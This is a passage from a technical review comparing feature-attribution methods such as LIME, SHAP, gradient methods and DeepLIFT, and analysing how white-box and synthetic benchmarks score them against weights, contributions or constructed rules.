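| LIME with bins | Contribution of the bin | The other bins | Outputs | Thousands of outputs | Depends on the bins |
| Occlusion | Contribution | One replacement value | Outputs | d + 1 outputs | 1, 1 |
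| Permutation importance | Global reliance | Other rows | Outputs and true answers | One run over the data per feature | No local score |

### Why "gradient versus SHAP" is not a clean split

Gradient methods use the model's internals and LIME does not, but SHAP can be estimated either way. SHAP is the name of a quantity, and several programs use the internals to estimate it because that is faster.

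TreeSHAP uses the branching structure of decision trees, and of models that combine them, to compute exact Shapley values. Its running time is proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is 800,000 basic steps, regardless of the number of features. Gradients don't help with trees because a tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. TreeSHAP can fill in absent features independently from background data, or it can use the proportions of training examples that went down each branch, which approximates conditional filling. Sarpong and Commey note that the two settings give different scores whenever features are correlated, so two people who both report using TreeSHAP may get different rankings for the same model.

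GradientSHAP, also called Expected Gradients, draws a random background row x′ and a random point on the line from it to the input, and averages

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. With the single baseline (0, 0), it would assign the product function's two features 2/3 and 1/3, not their Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2. So despite its name, it matches Integrated Gradients when that method and SHAP disagree.

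DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks that replaces each unit's slope with the change in the unit's output from its baseline value divided by the change in its input. For the plateau function between 0 and 2, this ratio is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance gives 1, so DeepLIFT avoids saturation in a single backward pass. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over background rows to approximate Shapley values. But Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that compute the same function and get different DeepLIFT scores, because the ratios depend on how the network arranges its steps. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and every method that uses only outputs give both networks the same scores.

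LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, but on raw features it estimates a slope, as gradient methods do. Its ranking should therefore resemble SmoothGrad's more than KernelSHAP's.

Koenen and Wright group neural network attribution methods by what they measure: sensitivity, contribution from an implied baseline (usually zero), contribution from a chosen baseline, or contribution relative to the average prediction. These groups help in interpreting comparisons between methods. A "gradient versus SHAP" study might compare a sensitivity with a contribution, or it might compare Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline with SHAP using background data, where much of the disagreement could come from the baselines. A comparison that isolates the methods would use Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley from the same reference point, as *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients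 for Local Explanation* (2022) does.

### Probability or log-odds

Neural network classifiers typically compute an unbounded score and then convert it into a probability p between 0 and 1, and an attribution method can explain either one. With two classes, the score is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Ribeiro and colleagues apply LIME to the probability, while Koenen and Wright note that most attribution methods for neural networks explain the score. Someone who runs these methods with their usual settings may therefore be explaining two different functions.

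With two classes, taking the plain gradient of the probability instead of the log-odds changes the size of the feature scores but not their order. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-odds times p(1 − p), which is the same for all features. At p = 0.99, this factor makes every score about a hundred times smaller. With three or more classes, the order can change, because the probability of one class also depends on the model's scores for the others.

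Even with only two classes, features can rank differently on the log-odds than on the probability. Suppose a model adds separate feature effects, including +2 from feature A and −1 from feature B, to get log-odds of −2, or a probability of 12%. By occlusion on the log-odds, A matters twice as much as B. Removing A lowers the log-odds to −4 and the probability to 2%, a change of 10 percentage points. Removing B raises the log-odds to −1 and the probability to 27%, a change of 15 points. B ranks first on the probability scale because a probability that is already low has little room to fall. Shapley values can reverse in the same way when there are at least three features. A model that is additive in log-odds also has interactions on the probability scale, so methods that agree exactly on the log-odds can disagree on the probability.

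The signs of the scores depend on which predicted class is being explained. In the Titanic example, LIME's scores were +0.41 for sex, −0.16 for age and −0.03 for passenger class, all opposite in sign to SHAP's. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest that interactions caused the differences. But +0.41 for being male would be a strange finding about survival on the Titanic, and a LIME run that explained the probability of death would also have reversed every sign. Switching between survival and death doesn't change the absolute sizes of the scores, so it could not explain why LIME ranks the features sex, age, passenger class while SHAP ranks them age, passenger class, sex.

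## Which methods recover a ranking that can be read from the model's formula?

Two attribution methods often rank features differently for the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a second study, 25 participants, about half of them academics, looked at conflicting explanations of a neural network's output and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of disagreements and Gradient×Input in only 7%. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory or a newer paper, that one explanation matched their intuition, and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons shows which ranking is faithful to the model. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, KernelSHAP and Gradient×Input even give identical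 scores.

Some of the disagreement comes from methods measuring different things. On an image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP both estimate the contributions of image patches, and their rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. But at the level of single pixels, every pair of gradient methods disagreed strongly, even pairs that measure similar quantities, so differences in what the methods measure can't explain all of the disagreement.

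Testing attribution methods on a white-box model can show which one is wrong, which comparing them with each other cannot do. Four studies have run such tests. Two used the model's weights as the ground truth, and SHAP did badly in both. The other two used feature contributions, and SHAP came last in one and easily first in the other.

### Agreement measures

Krishna and colleagues proposed six measures of agreement between two explanations. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, an open-source benchmark for attribution methods, use all six to compare a method's scores with known true scores. One is the Spearman correlation, which they call rank correlation. The others are:

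- Feature agreement is another name for top-k overlap.
- Rank agreement is the share of the top k places that the same feature occupies in both rankings.
- Sign agreement is the share of the top k features that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same feature, in the same place, with the same sign.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both rankings put in the same order.

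In the loan applicant's rankings by weight and by contribution, savings is the only feature in both top-2 lists. It ranks second with a positive score in both, so the first four measures on the list all equal 0.5. Pairwise rank agreement is 0 because every pair is in the opposite order. Two random rankings would score 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement on average, so a score of 0.5 is as bad as a Spearman correlation of 0.

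### Tests that take the weights as the truth

Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each of eight tabular datasets, seven real and one synthetic. A logistic regression computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. In the HELOC dataset, for example, the model uses 23 features to predict whether a homeowner who applied for a line of credit will repay it. The team rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, took the weights as the true scores for every input, and tested six methods on up to 1,000 inputs per dataset.

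The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 1.000 with the weights on all eight datasets. The other three methods did as follows:

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Gradient×Input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELOC | 0.946 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| Adult Income | 0.876 | 0.319 | 0.215 |
| COMPAS | 0.981 | 0.287 | 0.320 |
| German Credit | 0.995 | −0.001 | 0.122 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.920 | −0.053 | −0.006 |
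| Pima Indians Diabetes | 0.986 | −0.047 | −0.047 |
| Framingham Heart Study | 0.991 | 0.208 | 0.280 |
| Synthetic | 0.973 | 0.868 | 0.895 |

Gradients and LIME scored far higher than SHAP, which often did no better than chance. The gradient's score was guaranteed, because its attributions are the weights times a common factor, p(1 − p), so it ranks the features exactly as the weights do. SmoothGrad also ranks them this way.

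The perfect score of Integrated Gradients is stranger, because that method measures contributions. For a logistic regression and a baseline of zero, its score for feature i is

xᵢ × wᵢ × (the average of p(1 − p) along the line from the baseline to the input).

The last factor is again the same for all features, so Integrated Gradients should rank them by weight times value, as Gradient×Input does, and should also have scored 0.291 on HELOC. Its score of 1.000 makes sense only if the program left out xᵢ, and the paper's appendix confirms that Agarwal and colleagues had switched off the option that multiplies by the inputs. They therefore tested an average gradient, which measures sensitivity, under the name Integrated Gradients.

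Gradient×Input is exact for the linear log-odds, so its score of 0.291 on HELOC is the average Spearman correlation between two correct rankings of the same model, one by weight and one by weight times value. Because the correlation is symmetric, if the benchmark had taken weight times value as the truth, Gradient×Input would have scored 1.000 and the gradient, SmoothGrad and the average gradient would have scored 0.291.

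SHAP's scores are close to those of Gradient×Input on most of the datasets. The appendix lists no background data for SHAP, so the program may have used a baseline of zero, which would make the two methods compute nearly the same thing. This is an inference from the scores, but it would also explain why both methods score high on the synthetic data. Most of the synthetic features cluster around a few points, and after rescaling, most values of a feature lie at a similar distance from zero. Both methods would then multiply the weights by nearly equal distances, which hardly changes their order.

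The paper does not state whether the rank correlation counts signs, though the results suggest that it uses absolute values. No input is negative after rescaling, so weight times value never has the opposite sign to the weight. If signs counted, features with positive weights would rank above those with negative weights in both lists, and Gradient×Input could hardly have scored −0.006 on Give Me Some Credit unless nearly all the weights had the same sign.

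The paper also describes averaging the top-k measures over every possible k. For HELOC's 23 features, this would give two random rankings an average feature agreement of 0.52, but the reported figure for random scores is 0.149. Averaging only over k = 1 to 6, about the top quarter of the features, gives 0.152, and using the top quarter also roughly reproduces the random scores on the other datasets. These measures therefore seem to cover only the top quarter of each ranking, which is arguably the part users care about most.

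LIME did well here because Agarwal and colleagues turned off its default bins and drew samples close to the input, settings under which it estimates slopes. Its mistakes were mostly swaps between features with similar weights. On the synthetic data, its rank correlation was 0.973, but its rank agreement was only 0.433, because a single swap near the top puts two features in the wrong position.

Potyka and colleagues ran a similar test on three datasets with only continuous features: 768 patients from the Pima Indians diabetes data, 1,372 genuine and forged banknotes, and 569 breast tumours. They again treated a logistic regression's weights as the truth, but they seem to have kept the signs, so a large negative weight would rank last. They also tested SILO, which uses a random forest to choose similar training examples and then fits a line to them.

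| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pima Indians | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Breast tumours | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |

Potyka and colleagues tried other settings for SHAP without improving its results, and concluded that it did not capture the classifier's true behaviour at all. SHAP was also the slowest method, taking about three seconds to explain one tumour, while LIME took 19 milliseconds and the gradient took 0.02 milliseconds.

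SILO's failure on the tumours is more clearly a real error. Several of the 30 features measure size in different ways and rise and fall together, so a line fitted to real tumours can't easily separate their effects. For the first tumour in the test set, SILO gave "worst radius" a large negative score, although its weight in the model is one of the largest positive ones. LIME avoids this problem by altering the features independently.

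### Why SHAP had to lose

For a linear model with independent filling, exact SHAP gives feature j the score

φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − the mean of feature j in the background data).

A program that computes SHAP values perfectly will therefore disagree with the weights whenever the features lie at different enough distances from their averages.

With signs kept, the expected score of exact SHAP is close to zero regardless of the weights. The loan applicant's contributions of 0.3, 2 and 3 have a correlation of −1 with the weights. A second applicant with the same values but opposite signs has contributions of −0.3, −2 and −3. These rank income first and years at address last, so the correlation is +1 and the two applicants average to zero. If the features are distributed symmetrically around their averages, every applicant has an equally likely counterpart with the signs reversed, so the average over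 all applicants is also zero. Real data are somewhat lopsided, and Potyka and colleagues explained the probability rather than the log-odds, so small departures from zero like theirs are unsurprising.

The SHAP scores for the first tumour make good sense as contributions, although Potyka and colleagues described the individual scores as looking quite random. Six features measure the tumour's radius, perimeter and area, each as a mean and as a worst value. Their weights are all large, from 1.4 to 2.3, but their SHAP scores are all within 0.006 of zero, as one would expect for a tumour of about average size. The two texture features have the largest SHAP scores, 0.060 and 0.038, as they would if the texture were well above average. For 20 of the 30 features, the SHAP score and the weight had opposite signs, which for a contribution means that the feature's value is below average.

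For the same tumour, LIME's scores had the same sign as the weight for 29 of the 30 features. With the default bins, the sign would usually have flipped for features in the lowest bin, so Potyka and colleagues must have turned the bins off too. LIME's good results in both studies therefore apply to a setting that many users of tabular LIME never choose.

### Tests that take contributions as the truth

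*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) used weight times value as the true score and ranked features by absolute score. It tested LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation, which replaces one feature of an input with values from other rows and averages the change in output. All three methods explained the log-odds instead of the probability, so the output being explained was a sum of one term per feature. The 20 datasets include all three that Potyka and colleagues used. The first two columns below give Potyka and colleagues' correlations with the weights, and the last two give Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues' correlations with weight times value, with standardised features.

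| Dataset | LIME, weights | SHAP, weights | LIME, contributions | SHAP, contributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pima Indians | 0.976 | 0.166 | 0.775 | 0.856 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | −0.073 | 0.810 | 0.898 |
| Breast tumours | 0.986 | 0.272 | 0.811 | 0.833 |

The comparison is not exact, because the two teams trained their own models and only one seems to have kept signs. Still, on all three datasets SHAP is far behind LIME in one test and slightly ahead in the other, and the tests differ mainly in what counted as correct.

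Over all 20 datasets, however, SHAP had the lowest average correlation. For logistic regression, the averages were 0.550 for local permutation, 0.497 for LIME and 0.396 for SHAP. The team also tested naive Bayes, a classifier whose log-odds are a sum of terms that compare how likely each feature's value is in the two classes. Its averages were 0.629 for local permutation, 0.552 for LIME and 0.401 for SHAP. Results varied widely between datasets. For logistic regression, SHAP's correlation ranged from 0.898 on the banknote data to −0.301 on travel insurance data. LIME came first for both models when the team used Euclidean or cosine similarity instead of Spearman correlation.

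These averages are puzzling, because exact SHAP should do very well in this test. Standardising a feature sets its mean to zero, so if SHAP's background data have the same mean as the training data, wⱼ(xⱼ − mean) is exactly wⱼxⱼ. On a dataset with only numerical features, such as Pima Indians, the correlation should be 1. The paper doesn't explain the shortfall, but its results offer some clues. The most informative ones come from a further experiment, in which the team scaled the numerical features in three ways before training the logistic regressions:

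| Scaling | Value that becomes zero | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Mean | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Robust | Median | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
| Min-max | Minimum | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |

The choice of scaling barely changed the models' predictive accuracy, but it changed the scores treated as true. Weight times value measures a feature's contribution relative to zero, and each scaling method sets zero at a different point in the feature's original units. A feature value just above the minimum therefore gets a tiny true score after min-max scaling and perhaps a large one after standardising.

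Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues did not explain why scaling mattered so much for logistic regression and so little for naive Bayes. The difference is probably because each term of naive Bayes compares two probability densities at the same feature value. Shifting or stretching the feature moves both densities along with the value, so the term stays the same, and the true scores are the same under all three kinds of scaling.

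SHAP's results with robust scaling suggest that the SHAP program used the median of each feature, or something close to it, as its baseline. When zero was the median, SHAP's correlation rose to between 0.96 and 0.99 on five datasets, including 0.985 on Pima Indians and 0.977 on the breast tumours. The largest change was on Spambase, a dataset of emails whose features are mostly word frequencies, where the correlation rose from 0.244 to 0.967. Most words are missing from most emails, so their median frequency is zero and their mean is above zero. With the median as the baseline, a missing word contributes nothing, whereas after standardising, the supposed truth gives it a score for being below average.

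Categorical features probably account for much of the remaining gap. The team encoded them as one-hot columns, one per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the rest. Suppose a lender's model has a column for renters with a weight of 2, and half the applicants rent. A homeowner has a 0 in this column, so weight times value is 0. But exact SHAP with an average baseline gives the column 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1, because not renting lowers the applicant's score relative to the average. With a median baseline, an applicant in the most common category can get a SHAP score of 0 for a column that has a high score in the supposed truth, which might explain how SHAP's correlation became negative on the insurance data.

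Random sampling of coalitions is a less likely cause. When the log-odds are linear, KernelSHAP's regression fits every coalition perfectly, so any sufficiently varied sample gives the exact coefficients unless a setting forces small ones to zero. SHAP's 0.396 seems to result more from a mismatch between two baselines than from errors in SHAP.

Local permutation's lead is also hard to interpret. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found it surprising and had no good explanation. By the formula in their paper, the method's attribution for a feature in a linear model is wⱼ × (mean − xⱼ), which is the exact SHAP value with its sign reversed. Since they ignored signs, the method should have scored 1 on Pima Indians with standardised features, but it scored 0.593. Their program may have computed something other than the formula, such as an average of absolute changes. That average stays well above zero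 for a feature at its mean, so it depends more on the weight.

### Models with curves and interactions

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) extended the test to nonlinear models. Each model is a sum of terms, such as x₁ + log(x₁x₄), and each term can be any function of one or more features. A term's true contribution is its value for the given input. Some of the models were randomly generated formulas. Others were neural networks or smooth curves fitted to real data, with a structure that kept the terms separate.

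When a term contains several features, there is no single correct way to divide its contribution among them. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add up a method's scores for the features that share terms and compare the total with the sum of those terms. They also convert each method's output into the same kind of contribution. They multiply each LIME slope by the feature's value, and they add the terms' average value to SHAP's scores, which are relative to that average.

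They measure error by cosine distance, which compares the directions of the true and estimated contributions as vectors. It is 0 if the two lists are proportional, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite. The signs of the contributions affect the distance, but the order of the small ones hardly does. For example, true contributions of 10, 0.2 and 0.1 and estimates of 10, 0.1 and 0.2 have a cosine distance of 0.0001, although the Spearman correlation between their orders is 0.5.

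On real data, SHAP had the lowest error in every comparison. Its error was at most 0.003 for six models of house prices, reoffending and home equity loans (HELOC), and 0.049 for a network that recognises handwritten digits. LIME's error ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the HELOC data, where SHAP had agreed poorly with the weights, its errors were 0.003 and 0.001, while LIME's were 0.949 and 0.193.

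Much of the result again follows from how the true contribution is defined. For a sum of single-feature terms, the exact SHAP value of a feature is its term minus the term's average. Adding the average back gives the true contribution, so any remaining error must come from the estimation. The correction is legitimate, but it also supplies part of the answer. If a term averages about 10 and is 10.2 for this input, SHAP's estimate of the 0.2 difference can be badly wrong and the corrected value will still be very close to 10.2.

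LIME calculates a feature's contribution by multiplying a slope by the feature's value, which is correct for a straight line through zero but not for a curve. On the flat part of the plateau function, for example, LIME would give a contribution of 0 when the true one is 1. Bends in fitted curves would cause the same kind of error, which may be why LIME did much worse on those curves than on neural networks for the same data.

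Carmichael and Scheirer also tested SHAPR, a version of SHAP with conditional filling. It did worse than ordinary SHAP on every real dataset where they ran it, with errors of 0.111 to 0.209. This surprised them, but it should be expected when features are correlated, because conditional filling also credits a feature for what it predicts about other features.

On 2,000 randomly generated formulas, every method's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. SHAP still did best. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the formulas, including the harder ones with many features, which made its average look better than it should.

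SHAP's growing error presumably comes from KernelSHAP's estimates, because exact Shapley values with independent filling would have no error in this test even with interactions. A term that involves only x₁ and x₂ adds nothing to the Shapley values of other features. By completeness, its contributions to the values of x₁ and x₂ sum to the term minus its average, and the test checks only that sum. When a model has interactions, KernelSHAP's linear fit is no longer exact, so its scores depend on which coalitions it sampled. This error is a real loss of fidelity, unlike SHAP's low correlation with the weights.

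### Are weights or contributions the right truth?

Potyka and colleagues argue that a logistic regression's weights give the true direction and order of its features' effects, even on the probability scale. They extend the argument to neural networks, where they take the gradient as the closest thing to a ground truth. On their networks, LIME's correlation with the gradient was 0.84 to 0.94, and SHAP's was 0.26 to 0.30. Potyka and colleagues also doubt that SHAP scores have a clear meaning for continuous features, since Shapley's theory concerns players who are either in or out of a game. They concede that what the scores should represent is a philosophical question.

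For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average. This is as clear as the weight itself, so the doubt about SHAP's meaning seems misplaced here. Computing it requires no sampling when the formula is known.

Carmichael and Scheirer object to testing methods against a model's coefficients when those methods do not estimate coefficients. SHAP returns contributions, so a tester has to multiply each coefficient by the feature's value and adjust for the baseline before comparing them. LIME does return coefficients, but for standardised features, so they need converting if the model uses other units. Carmichael and Scheirer criticise two earlier studies on these grounds, but the criticism applies equally to SHAP's results in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues and by Potyka and colleagues.

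The objection is correct if the test is meant to check whether SHAP computes what it was designed to compute. But knowing that its correlations with the weights are low is still useful to someone who planned to use SHAP for another purpose. For example, a homeowner who wants to know which part of their credit record would move the score most if it changed slightly needs a sensitivity ranking. On the HELOC data, even a perfect list of contributions relative to zero has an average correlation of only 0.291 with that ranking, so it would be a poor guide for the homeowner.

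Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, like Carmichael and Scheirer, defend simple models as a screening test, arguing that a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on complex ones. This is reasonable when a method miscalculates the quantity it is designed to estimate, as KernelSHAP does for models with many interactions. But rejecting SHAP for its −0.073 on the banknotes or LIME for its error of 0.949 on the home equity loans would be a mistake, because each test largely measured a quantity that the method doesn't estimate.

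## How do the methods compare on neural networks trained on constructed tasks?

Nobody can read a feature ranking from the weights of a large neural network, so researchers often construct a task whose answer they know. They choose a rule, such as approving applicants whose loan score 3a + 2b + c is above zero. They generate random applicants, label them by the rule and train a network on them. Then they run attribution methods on the network and compare the attribution scores with the rule. Most of these tasks include noise features, which are not part of the rule, so a method can also fail by assigning importance to them.

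Tests on constructed tasks compare an attribution method with the rule that defines the task, whereas white-box tests compare it with the model itself. Comparing a method with the rule is fair only if the network has learned that rule.

### A network need not follow its rule

Agarwal and colleagues explain the problem using an objection that Faber and colleagues raised in 2021. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A network can then predict accurately from C and D alone. A method that ranks C and D first would be right about that network but score badly on the test. Faber and colleagues also warned about redundant evidence, which *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes for networks that classify graphs. When a label has several correct explanations, a test that compares a method with only one of them can give a correct answer a low score.

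Agarwal and colleagues tried to close the gap with a data generator called SynthGauss. It draws points with 20 features from ten well-separated clusters. Within a cluster the features are independent, and each cluster has its own random rule, which uses about a quarter of the features. They state a theorem that the most accurate model possible must rank each cluster's features as the rule does. They argue that if a model ranked them differently, one could build a more accurate model that followed the rule.

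That last step fails in general, because accuracy depends only on the predicted labels. Let s be the loan score and d a noise feature. The model s(1 + d²) always has the same sign as s, so it makes the same decisions with the same accuracy. But if our applicant with s = 5.3 has d = 1, the model's slope is 10.6 for the noise feature and only 6 for income.

The features are also not independent across clusters. Each cluster's centre lies six standard deviations from the origin along its own axis, so a network needs the features that mark the clusters to determine which rule applies, even in clusters whose rule does not use them. A method that measures contributions could therefore correctly credit these features. The network that Agarwal and colleagues trained on this data classified only 90.32% of test points correctly, and they did not compare its attributions with the rule.

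In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) uses a simpler safeguard, dropping every test case that the network misclassifies because the network may have reached the wrong answer through other features. This removes 8% to 16% of the cases. But a network that relies on C and D is right most of the time, so the filter would keep most of the cases that worried Faber and colleagues.

Testers can also construct the data but take the truth from the trained network. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, computed a network's Shapley values with conditional filling, which is practical when the feature distribution is known. With a correlation of 0.5 between features, SHAP's scores correlated with these values at 0.810 and LIME's at 0.711. SHAPR, which also uses conditional filling, reached 0.930, although it did worse than ordinary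 SHAP in tests by Carmichael and Scheirer, who used a different quantity as the truth. Taking the truth from the network answers Faber's objection, but the tester still has to choose which quantity to use as the truth.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the network's weights by hand so that it follows the rule perfectly. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data, because hand-set networks may not resemble real ones.

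### Three tasks with noise features

Katakam's test is a recent example of the usual design. Each task has 5,000 cases, 20 standardised features and three classes. The rule computes a score for each class, adds some random noise and picks the class with the highest score:

- On the linear task, each score is a weighted sum of the same five features.
- On the sparse task, the scores are sin(x₀) + x₁², x₂x₃ + x₄ and cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃².
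- On the interaction task, they are x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄.

A feature's true score is the slope of the rule's class score times the feature's distance from its mean, ignoring the sign. This makes it a kind of contribution, and it describes the rule, not the trained network. The results below are averages over four random seeds, each with new data and a new network. "SHAP" here means DeepExplainer, an implementation of DeepSHAP, run with 200 background rows. DeepExplainer uses the network's internals, so its results don't carry over to KernelSHAP. The noise share is the fraction of a method's total score that goes to noise features.

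| Method | Spearman: linear | Sparse | Interaction | Noise share: linear | Sparse | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 |

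No method could realistically have reached a correlation of 1 on these tasks, so these correlations are better than they look. On the linear task, all 15 noise features tie at a true score of zero, while a trained network almost never gives them identical scores. If tied features share their average rank, a method that ranks the five used features perfectly and above all the noise gets a correlation of only 0.76. The limit is probably lower on the other tasks, where each class score contains only two to four features. If the true scores cover only the winning class, as they do on the linear task, the limit is between 0.52 and 0.70, depending on the class. SHAP's fall from 0.642 to 0.511 may therefore be a poor measure of how well it handles curves.

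Comparisons within a task are more informative. LIME ranked second on the linear task and last on the two nonlinear tasks. It probably did worse on the nonlinear tasks because a straight line fitted over a wide neighbourhood misses effects that cancel out. The function x² falls on one side of zero and rises on the other, so the line's slope is close to zero. Similarly, x₀x₁ rises with x₀ when x₁ is positive and falls when x₁ is negative. On both nonlinear tasks, LIME gave over 60% of its total score to noise features. Scoring every feature equally would have given them 75% and 70%.

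Gradient×Input shows roughly how far the networks were from the rule. Because the features have a mean of zero, it applies the same formula to the network that Katakam applies to the rule, without approximation. If the network had closely followed the rule's class scores, the correlation for Gradient×Input on the linear task should have been about 0.76. It was 0.521, so the difference must come from the network.

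One reason may be that the labels don't determine the class scores. Suppose one class has the score 3a + 2b and another has 3a + c, where a is income. Income adds the same amount to both, so it never affects which is higher, and a network that has to choose between them can ignore it. But by Katakam's definition, income gets a large true score whenever it is far from the mean. On the sparse task, the first class's own score contains only x₀ and x₁, but whether that score is highest depends on x₂, x₃ and x₄ through the other classes' scores.

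Lee and colleagues take the opposite view of such shared features. In one of their tests, some features add the same amount to every class score, and methods are penalised for giving those features any credit for the predicted probability. On hand-set networks, every method passed except DeepLIFT, which had an average error of 62.9. The cause was a fault in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods, which applied a normalisation step to the probabilities instead of the class scores. Correcting the fault reduced the error to zero.

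The networks may also have used the noise features. On the sparse and interaction tasks, they classified every training case correctly, even though random noise had changed some of the labels. They must have memorised the mislabelled cases, and the noise features would have helped to tell these apart from their neighbours. If the networks did use these features, some of the noise share in the table describes them accurately. Shuffling the noise features and measuring how much the output changes would test this, but Katakam doesn't report doing so.

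This affects how to interpret the success of AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method. It multiplies the network's gradient by a matrix built from the gradients at all the training inputs, then by each feature's distance from its mean. The matrix suppresses directions in which the training gradients are weak, so noise features lose much of their credit. That brings the scores closer to the rule, but it could move them further from what the network did with a particular input. The method's lead also disappeared when Katakam compared global rankings on real data by retraining. These three tasks alone don't yet justify preferring it to SHAP.

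### Telling used features from noise

Koenen and Wright ran simulations that test separately whether a method measures contributions correctly and whether it can identify which features matter at all. They generated the outcome by adding up a separate effect for each feature, plus random noise. The effects of continuous features are straight lines, bent lines or functions with jumps. The features are uncorrelated and don't interact.

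For the first question, they measured the correlation between true effect and attribution over 1,000 test cases for each of 12 features, and repeated this with 200 trained networks. For continuous features, the correlations of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad scattered around zero, as expected of methods that measure sensitivity. Gradient×Input did well on linear effects but only moderately on nonlinear ones. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, with the average input as their baseline, had high correlations throughout. So did DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, which average over many baselines and were somewhat better at capturing weak effects.

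The second simulation has 20 features, only ten of which affect the outcome. For each test case, Koenen and Wright took a method's ten highest-ranked features by absolute score and counted how many belonged to the true ten, regardless of order. Because both lists have ten entries, their F1 score is the same as the top-10 overlap. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

The plain gradient, which had failed the first test, was nearly perfect for linear effects and categorical features. Methods that return contributions are at a disadvantage here, because a noise feature can easily outrank an important feature whose value is close to the baseline. Katakam's linear task shows a similar pattern, because its true top five are always the five features used. LIME recovered 91.5% of them, SHAP 80.1% and Integrated Gradients 68.5%. Katakam's settings suggest that LIME ran without binning the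 features and so returned slopes, which would explain its lead.

Methods that use many baselines were the most reliable at finding the ten features, and they overtook the gradient on nonlinear effects when the networks were trained on plenty of data. Saturation may be the reason, since the flat parts of an effect probably become flatter as the network learns the rule better.

More surprisingly, the methods with many baselines also clearly beat those with a single average baseline, although the two groups had done almost equally well in the first simulation. Koenen and Wright suggest that a single baseline may shift the scores and so disturb the ranking, or that averaging over many baselines may give unimportant features smaller scores.

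Both effects require a nonlinear network, because in a linear model the average score over many baselines equals the score from the average baseline. Suppose a feature x has a standard normal distribution and contributes x² to the output. Measured from the average input, x = 0, its score is x², which is below 0.1 for 25% of people. Measured from many background rows, its score is x² − 1, because the average of x² is 1. The absolute value of this score is below 0.1 for only 5% of people, so the feature rarely ranks among the noise features. Averaging also helps when the network has learned a small false curve for a noise feature, because subtracting the curve's average leaves smaller squared scores overall than subtracting its value at any single point.

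DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP outperformed the model-agnostic version of SHAP. All three approximate the same Shapley values, so the difference can't come from SHAP estimating the wrong quantity. Sampling error is a plausible cause, because Koenen and Wright used only 50 samples for SHAP, which is few for 20 features. A larger sample might remove the difference. The best method used a DeepLIFT rule that handles positive and negative inputs to each unit separately, so that their effects are still counted when they cancel out.

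### Interactions and cancellations

Each test by Lee and colleagues checks a single behaviour, like a unit test in software. All the methods had errors close to zero on a plain weighted sum. The table below gives the mean squared error of the scores on four harder tests, first for the hand-set network and then for the trained one. "Shapley sampling" estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders. The scores have different scales, so errors are only comparable within a column.

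| Method | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zeros | Logical AND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient×Input | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.899 / 0.953 | 0.094 / 0.066 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.044 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.010 / 0.045 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.355 / 0.187 |
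| LIME | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.000 / 0.247 | 0.064 / 0.072 |

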